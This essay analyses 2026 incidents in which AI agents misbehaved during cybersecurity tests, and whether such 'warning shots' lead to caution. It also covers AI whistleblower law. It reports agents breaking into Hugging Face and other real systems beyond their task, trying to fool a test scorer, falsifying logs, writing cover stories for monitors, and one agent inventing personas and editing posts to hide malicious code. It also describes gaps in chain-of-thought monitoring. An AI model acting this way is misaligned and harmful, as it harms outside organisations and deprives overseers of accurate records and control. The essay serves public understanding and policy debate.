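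- On July 4 the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. The next day's investigation found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the known holes and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

The repair wiped the message board, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't realise that the board existed or what it meant. On July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had built a new board. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of one of its research clusters. An alert on July 19 finally led to a proper investigation. The next day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it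 made this public on July 21.

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into another company, and almost ten weeks passed between the first note and the discovery. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

The failure happened partly because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests. The monitors read the written reasoning a model produces as it works, and they already covered many training runs and most internal coding work. When OpenAI later ran its current monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is reassuring about the monitor, though OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident.

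### What the agents wanted

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

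The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software in a specified way and bring back a secret code. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Many of the agents had in effect been given impossible tasks, and they kept trying.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task without doing the task. The published description of the test led them to believe that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the code, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records that showed how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues judged this a more important motive than stealing answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, but it agrees that worries about the scorer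 kept many of them going after they had the code. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't in fact check how an agent had got its code, so the attack didn't raise any agent's score.

This mixture of strength and foolishness supports the view that abilities are uneven. The agents got into a well-defended company, divided up the work and recruited others for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. They did this because of a misunderstanding, and discussed it in thousands of messages that investigators could read afterwards. Some agents refused. One saw what the others on the board were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and left. But at the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was wrong and outside their task.

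At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, which is harder to put down to rashness. In about 7% of the records, the agents had succeeded in places, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The trials were small, and wherever the agents explained themselves, they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But investigators would read the same records, and an agent that can falsify them to pass a test could also falsify them to hide its actions, if it ever wanted to.

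The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from July 7 to July 13. The events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network were outside their scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### The incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in three incidents among 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so, unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't have to break out of anything.

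The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it realised it was on the real internet.

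On July 30 Anthropic considered all this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in its September 9 assessment it judged the behaviour misaligned in two respects. The models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, which the company calls biased reasoning, and they had recklessly taken harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued in most reruns, so its original decision to stop now looks partly like luck.

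At the same time, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. In all four, it found no attempt by a model to hide its actions, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

In a British test, an agent did try to hide its misbehavior. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and July 28, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another identity. The maintainer refused the code, and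 UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Google later confirmed break-ins by its own models.

### Who noticed, and who would have told

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody then talks about it. Both conditions affect which cases are on the record.

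| What the AIs did | When it began | How it came to light | Delay before the responsible organisation understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents communicated and went online without permission | May 12 | Staff saw parts of it in late May, but the leaders handling the later outage didn't know | About ten weeks |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face's own security systems, then OpenAI's alert | Nine days |
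| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target | January | Anthropic's further search in August | About seven months |
| Three other Claude models attacked real targets | April at the earliest | Anthropic's review after OpenAI's announcement | Up to three months |
| Agents in UK AISI's test targeted real people and projects | July 25 | A general security alert about unusual traffic | Three days |

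People mostly noticed the agents because their activity was conspicuous. OpenAI's software store crashed under the volume of the agents' activity, and UK AISI's alert went off because an agent had sent data through a network known for disguising where traffic comes from. A more discreet AI could have done much of the same damage without causing the crash or triggering the alert. Anthropic's models made little effort to hide, yet they went unnoticed at both of the victims the company had managed to contact by the end of July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic had mostly been checking its tests by reviewing a sample of records afterwards.

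When an AI harms an outsider, the victim can report it whether or not the developer wants to. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the public and to the police before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reported what happened on the message board in May and June. OpenAI described those weeks in August, while explaining an attack that was already famous. Anthropic's August post similarly mentions models that exploited badly configured test environments without harming anyone outside them. The company found these cases when it went back and looked.

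The known cases probably understate how often AIs misbehave and overstate how often the misbehaviour hurts someone. That is mildly good news for the optimistic scenarios, since company records may contain more early evidence than the public has seen. Anthropic found its first three incidents after only a day of searching. It later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad as the four known incidents, which limits how much it can have missed. But the search first filtered for signs of internet access, so it was a poor way to find an AI that misbehaved offline, for example by sabotaging its research work, as Agent-4 does.

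The missing cases also limit what we can learn from the table about patient AIs. Every incident listed involves an AI that did something conspicuous, so the table would look the same whether there were no quiet, deceptive AIs or several.

### How much the incidents settle

These incidents do show that visible misbehaviour can come before catastrophe, which was once a prediction that a reasonable person could doubt. AIs able to break into companies were reckless enough to do it during a test, for the sake of a score, while their developers could still shut them down. A scenario in which an AI is caught misbehaving is therefore now fairly plausible.

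The shutdowns were less reassuring than they sound. By July 19 OpenAI's agents had read 956 of the company's stored secrets, according to Axios, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to blind its overseers would have looked for those credentials. The agents were after something else, and stopping them was easy partly because, as far as anyone has found, they weren't trying to survive.

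This is also why the incidents don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares. As far as investigators can tell, the agents only aimed to pass the test, so they had no long-term plan that exposure would ruin and no reason to wait. Their behaviour is evidence about AIs that want a high score too much. A misaligned AI that cares about what happens next year would have to choose between acting and waiting. None of the 2026 investigations found an AI that had made that choice, possibly because there were none.

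Mythos 5 has shown hints of the abilities a patient deceiver would need. When Anthropic's researchers questioned it about its attack, it was readier to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer, so what it disclosed depended on who it thought was watching. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These missed the attack because they too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

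Later models have behaved better, but the improvement is hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. They may be better aligned, or they may be better at recognising tests. Anthropic, which has an interest in the first explanation, says it is cautious about how far the results carry over to the real world. Its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the original incidents, and it couldn't find a single root cause afterwards.

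Future AIs may be harder to catch misbehaving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for UK AISI that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The delays in the table look worse if takeoff is fast. OpenAI needed ten weeks to understand what its agents had been doing, and in *AI 2027* ten weeks is enough to go from a model its makers can barely follow to one they can't supervise at all. The companies have since tightened their monitoring, and a lab that had been through the summer of 2026 would presumably react faster to an odd message board. But the time in which a dangerous AI can still be stopped is limited, and developers used up a good deal of it in 2026 without knowing that anything was wrong.

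### A 12% forecast

Some years ago Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, put the chance of a warning shot at 12%. OpenAI now calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which can make his estimate look badly wrong.

But Bensinger was using the term narrowly. He meant an event in which people widely believe AI has caused a very large amount of destruction, roughly as sudden as the attacks of September 11, 2001, and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so the event would have to kill at least about 300. None of the 2026 break-ins killed anyone. There have been several warning shots in the broad sense, but they don't meet Bensinger's definition, so the forecast is still open.

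He split the 12% by timing, giving a 6% chance of a shot more than six years before AGI destroys or saves the world and a 10% chance of one within the last six years. The two add up to more than 12% because both could happen. He called the numbers unstable and expected his colleagues to give quite different ones. He also doubted that a shot would help. Imagining a disaster in 2023 and AGI in 2050, he gave an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance that the disaster would make the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance that it would make it a lot better.

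## Will leaks get the warning out, and do they change decisions?

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two of the company's employees emailed top executives that they were worried nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra safeguards followed. The *New York Times* reported this on September 29, 2026, in an article that Marcus excerpted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). By then the attack had been public for ten weeks, so the emails could only explain what had gone wrong. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo reaches the same newspaper before Agent-4 has openly harmed anyone.

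A leak can fail at several points. An insider has to see the danger, be able to show it in a form that outsiders understand, accept the personal consequences, find an outlet, and reach somebody who can act. The two OpenAI employees completed most of these steps. They saw the problem, described it in plain English, and sent the description to people who could presumably have fixed it that week but had a release date to meet.

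### Where an insider can take a warning

An internal complaint is the easiest kind to make. The insider can include every confidential detail, the reader understands it, and a single order may fix the problem. But the reader is often the person whose plans the warning would upset.

A regulator has no release date to meet and can often demand documents. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. After press reports about the complaint and about rushed safety tests, five senators asked the company whether its employee agreements had kept people quiet, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The SEC can punish a company for stopping people from reporting to it, but it has no say over whether a model is safe to train. AI researchers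 have no equivalent of the dedicated aviation agency where American pilots can report safety concerns.

An outside evaluator such as METR can read a model's records and judge whether they are alarming or merely odd, which few reporters or officials could do. But evaluators depend on the company for access and can't order it to do anything.

The press has no formal power either, but people with power read it. On September 9, 2026, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions to answer within about two weeks. The first quoted an unnamed OpenAI staffer who had told *Time* magazine how the attack felt externally, in contrast with "related incidents" inside the company. The remark quickly led to a formal question from a senator, but that is still far from changing a decision.

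### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and people who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). The news site Vox reported the terms on May 17, and within about a week OpenAI had told former employees that it wouldn't hold them to the promise.

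This is the fastest success on record in AI, but it was an easy case. The evidence was a contract that anybody could read, OpenAI could fix the problem with a memo, and it lost nothing to its rivals by backing down.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024), and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from making up for the lack of oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. The signatories asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent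 experts, and to promise not to punish people who went public after everything else had failed.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Legislators have since acted on some of this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. The European Union began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act on August 2, 2026, the day regulators also started enforcing the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The United States has no equivalent federal law. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties.

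| | Who has protection | Which disclosures count | Where the report can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Any employee who reports a breach of the law | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Breaches of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
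| EU AI Act with the EU Whistleblower Directive | People with a working connection to an AI provider, including contractors, shareholders and managers | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, national authorities, the company and, under strict conditions, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposal | Employees. A version attached to the defence bill adds contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, as well as legal violations and security vulnerabilities | Congress, the Justice Department or a superior |

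SB 53 has some strong provisions. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* still finds many gaps in the law. It is unclear whether the employees "responsible" for incident risk include most of a company or only a few people on its safety team. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Contractors and outside evaluators are not protected, though companies often hire contractors to attack their models and look for flaws. An employee who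 expects 49 deaths would not meet the law's threshold. SB 53 does not forbid companies from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit.

The memo in *AI 2027* is a good test case for California's SB 53. Under that law, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agent-4's sabotage would arguably qualify. OpenBrain would then have 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and if it didn't, any employee could tell the attorney general that the company had broken the law.

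So the fictional researchers would have a legal way to report their concerns, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, such as by talking to the *New York Times*. The state's public records law doesn't cover their reports, though the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, or that the Office of Emergency Services could make a company change course. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. OpenBrain has a federal contract, so state protection could be weakest at the company with the closest ties to the federal government.

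European law is more generous on paper. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure channel that takes anonymous reports in any official EU language. The Whistleblower Directive also covers relatives of the person who reports, and it protects people who go public if there is an imminent danger or if the authorities have failed to act. The AI Office aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim, which published the article. OpenBrain loses its whole lead in less time than that. Most of the people with something to report work in California, where the directive presumably can't protect their jobs.

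The American bill would do more for them. It covers dangers that aren't illegal, with no threshold of 50 casualties, and a worker who suffers retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. But in June 2026 it was still in committee, more than a year after Grassley introduced it. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Sayidali and colleagues concluded that, as of August, it was unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body about it.

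### The October dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

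OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected them of passing on model designs. It also says the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position has good reason to worry about secrets getting out.

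The researchers answered on October 8 with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

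Both accounts could be mostly true. The three researchers may have shared only material they considered harmless, but through a channel the company's rules did not allow. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks got out. If the chats deleted themselves as intended, the researchers and the company may both be unable to prove their accounts.

SB 53 would probably not have helped much. METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt worked, are neither government bodies nor the researchers' superiors, so the law does not protect warnings to them. The researchers would have to argue that OpenAI was really punishing them for something they had told their managers or the authorities, and it is often hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. In January, OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was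 sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

Whatever OpenAI intended, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than whether the firings were justified. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the three researchers as writing that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal until the week before. The three had been in touch with the kind of outsider best able to understand a warning, and a colleague who notices something strange next year will remember what happened to them.

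The dismissals also drew attention to the earlier warnings. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with 11 sets of questions about the firings and the security incidents. They pointed out that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, on August 31, had not mentioned the two employees who raised the alarm before the attack. They also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on training and testing its most capable models until there was independent oversight. The attack, rather than a leak, had led to that pause, but the lawmakers used the leaked information to argue for extending it.

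### Two dozen anonymous sources

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources had described internal models far more powerful than anything on sale. The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, and others wanted to stop training new models. Sources also said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the monitors that read it. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

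OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

More than two dozen sources who know about the internal debates at two rival companies are hard to dismiss as a few disgruntled people. But Mills mostly reports what employees believe, without a test result or log that an outsider could examine, and the companies could answer in equally general terms. Much of it was also already public. More than 1,200 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and the head of alignment at Anthropic had written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. A leak that employees are worried adds little when executives already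 say publicly that they are worried. The claim about cover stories is different because it concerns something specific that particular models did. Documents could confirm it, but companies' confidentiality rules exist to protect those documents.

### What leaks have changed elsewhere

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of internal pages and gave them to the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal*. In mid-September the newspaper published company research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook disputed the newspaper's interpretation of the research, but within two weeks it paused work on a version of Instagram for children. More than forty states sued the company over harm to young users, but not until October 2023. The Senate passed a bill on children's online safety in July 2024,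 but it lapsed in the House.

Edward Snowden's leak shows how long a government programme can continue after it is exposed. Snowden was a contractor at the National Security Agency, and in June 2013 newspapers used his documents to reveal that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In June 2015 Congress voted to end the bulk collection, which stopped that November, nearly two and a half years after the first article. Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act and has lived in Russia since 2013.

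A regulator can act much faster if it already has the power it needs. Tyler Shultz, an employee at the blood-testing company Theranos, complained to its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2014 and got a scornful reply from her deputy. In September 2015 a former colleague, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal agency that licenses laboratories. Inspectors came that autumn, and the following July, ten months after Cheung's letter, the agency revoked the licence of the company's California laboratory. The *Wall Street Journal* was publishing its own investigation during the same period.

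These leaks are famous because they had an effect. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied a broader sample of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, and the SEC exposed 7%. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost responsibilities. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor the American bill offers such a reward. The study can't be used to estimate how often warnings fail, because its sample includes only frauds that someone exposed.

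The speed of the response seems to depend on who has to act and what they stand to lose. Facebook could shelve an unfinished product by itself, and the laboratory agency could revoke a licence, but changing the NSA programme took an act of Congress. Halting a leading AI model is more like the slow cases, because no American agency licenses such models and a company that stops by itself may lose its lead. In *AI 2027* the government responds to the leak within weeks by expanding a contract it already has with OpenBrain. That is faster than any of these governments managed, though the existing contract makes it more plausible.

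### Could the leak in the stories happen?

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Mills reports that people within the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Under SB 53, a developer has to publish a safety report when it makes a new model available to others. For a model it uses only internally, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months. If the companies kept their frontier models internal, outsiders would know far less about the most dangerous systems, and the public might learn about a particular one only through a leak.

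The chance of a timely leak depends heavily on how many people know about the danger. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of leaking it in time. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%, but if only ten know, it is under 10%. Before the leak, OpenBrain's secret project has only about ten experienced alignment researchers. If a few dismissals frighten people enough to halve each person's chance to 0.5%, the chances of a leak fall to about 63% and 5%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but they don't. A public dismissal can frighten a whole department at once, and a letter like the one in 2024 can give a dozen people the courage to sign together.

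But one determined person can be enough to get a warning out, and sometimes it is someone the organisation had hardly noticed. Snowden was a contractor in his twenties when he took documents from one of the most secretive agencies in the world. Haugen was one of tens of thousands of employees at Facebook. Many people at AI companies have thought for years about this exact situation, and some have already turned down fortunes over it. A memo as clear as the one in *AI 2027*, read by dozens of worried people, is unlikely to stay secret for long.

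A memo that clear may be harder to get. The OpenAI staff who handled the June 27 alert had evidence of the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they didn't see it as a danger, so a whistleblower had nothing to leak. If the next models do write cover stories to mislead their monitors, an insider may suspect something but have only a clean-looking log to show for it.

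## Will people who see a warning take it as a reason for caution?

Even when a warning gets out with good evidence behind it, people still have to decide what it means. The facts of the attack on Hugging Face were unusually clear. The company described it on July 16, 2026, OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its own agents were responsible, and hardly anybody disputed that AI had done the hacking. Within ten days, people who accepted those facts had drawn at least four lessons from them, and only one was to slow down AI development.

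### Four lessons from one attack

Law professor Kate Klonick's article for the legal site Lawfare, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), sorted the first reactions into three groups. Some people were mostly impressed, including Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, who called the agents' autonomy "quite mind-blowing". Others were alarmed. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, compared the leading models to biological weapons and renewed calls for an international ban. Security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". A company that takes this view will build a better test environment and carry on.

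Klonick leans towards the security specialists, and adds that OpenAI's apology also worked as an advertisement. She calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims, so that warnings about AI's power also help to sell it. She doesn't think OpenAI staged the attack. She worries that Congress will prepare for a machine too powerful to contain, for example by requiring a kill switch, when the evidence points to an ordinary company cutting corners. That would call for compulsory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders.

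Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that OpenAI turned a security failure into publicity, but that the failure has real implications well beyond one company, because AI models can do what people ask in ways nobody expected or wanted. Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* is more dismissive and cites security experts who found the agents inefficient and clumsy.

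Klonick wrote on July 29, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, which support her view that the company was careless. But that carelessness explains only how the agents got out, not why so many of them joined an attack they recognised as wrong. The agents' clumsiness is reassuring about them, but less so about their successors.

The fourth lesson was that the world needs more open AI. Hugging Face said a closed model had refused to help it investigate, and that it had detected the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weights model, which anybody can download and run. Nvidia and dozens of other companies then formed an alliance to build open tools for cyberdefence, as Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). Many safety advocates concluded the opposite. Open models are perhaps three to six months behind the ones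 that attacked Hugging Face, users can sometimes strip out their safeguards, and nobody can recall them once they are released. Dario Amodei said he had never wanted to ban open models, but that the government should test every model above a certain capability, open or closed, before release.

Most of these people kept roughly the views they already had. ControlAI already wanted a ban, and Nvidia already sold the chips that open models run on.

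### A conclusion, not an observation

The essayist Gwern had seen something similar happen in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched it, and people made memes about the threats and set them to music. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened, so anyone can call the event a minor bug that the developers have since fixed. Someone who promises to take the danger seriously after a warning shot is therefore promising only to respond to an event that they themselves find convincing.

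Gwern adds that early attempts at deception will probably look harmless or even endearing. A small child who threatens to kill you is funny because you know children nearly always grow into decent adults, but nobody has similar reason to expect an AI to grow out of deception.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how reasonable people can part ways here. Your odds after an event are your odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the event is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose three people hear about the Hugging Face attack:

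- A safety researcher starts with a 30% belief that advanced AI will be uncontrollable and thinks the attack is ten times likelier if so. The researcher moves to 81%.
- A politician accepts the same factor of ten but starts at 1%, and moves to 9%.
- A security engineer thinks a badly built test environment would have produced the attack either way. The factor is then 1, and the engineer doesn't move.

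None of them has made a mistake in reasoning. They disagree about the starting point and the factor, and the attack doesn't settle either question.

A study by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting, brought together people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise that to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. It seems odd that a laboratory finding would move them more than actual harm. Perhaps they assume that people would respond to a disaster on that scale, which would make a worse one less likely.

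Gwern's inference that there will be no warning shots at all is too strong, because evidence can rule out some readings even for people who would rather keep them. Anthropic, for example, eventually called its own models' behaviour in the break-ins misaligned, though this was unflattering to the company. But reaching that conclusion took six weeks and required a developer willing to investigate itself.

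### Getting used to it

People can also get used to alarming events. Gwern writes that major industrial accidents usually follow a series of smaller failures. Each time nothing terrible happens, people with deadlines conclude that the danger was overblown and carry on, until the safety margin runs out. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance. OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert looks like an example.

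Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "Lemoine effect," in which an alarm raised too early by the person most easily alarmed leads the public to ignore the subject, even after the technology has changed. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient, a claim hardly any experts accepted. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that when AIs try a little harder to escape, it won't be news, and that by the time an attempt works it will be too late.

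The year before the Hugging Face attack fits this fairly well. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several incidents that caused little stir:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful break-ins. The story reached the front pages, and Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.
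- Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had got out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions. This was deep inside a 244-page document.
- On July 1 a security firm described what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish.

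The next incident caused far more of a stir, including letters to OpenAI from a House subcommittee's leaders and fifteen Republican state attorneys general on a single day, so people don't automatically get used to such incidents. Digital Spirits suggests that the attack drew attention because it made a good story and because one of the leading labs had itself said the event was serious. But OpenAI's victim had already gone public, whereas a company whose AI had hurt nobody outside could mention the incident only on page 200 of a technical document.

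### Preparing people to understand

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. She imagines a misaligned AI killing several thousand intensive-care patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation suits their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another story or stopped following. The hospital deaths in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario work better as a warning because the company finds the explanation in its own logs.

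Her example of a warning that worked is ChatGPT, which she says led her to quit her job in another field and start campaigning. She knew a lot about language and had firm views on what a machine would need in order to talk, so when one did talk, she knew at once which beliefs she had to give up. She compares this to a row of dominoes she had spent years setting up. She says that what campaigners gain from a warning depends on the work they did before it.

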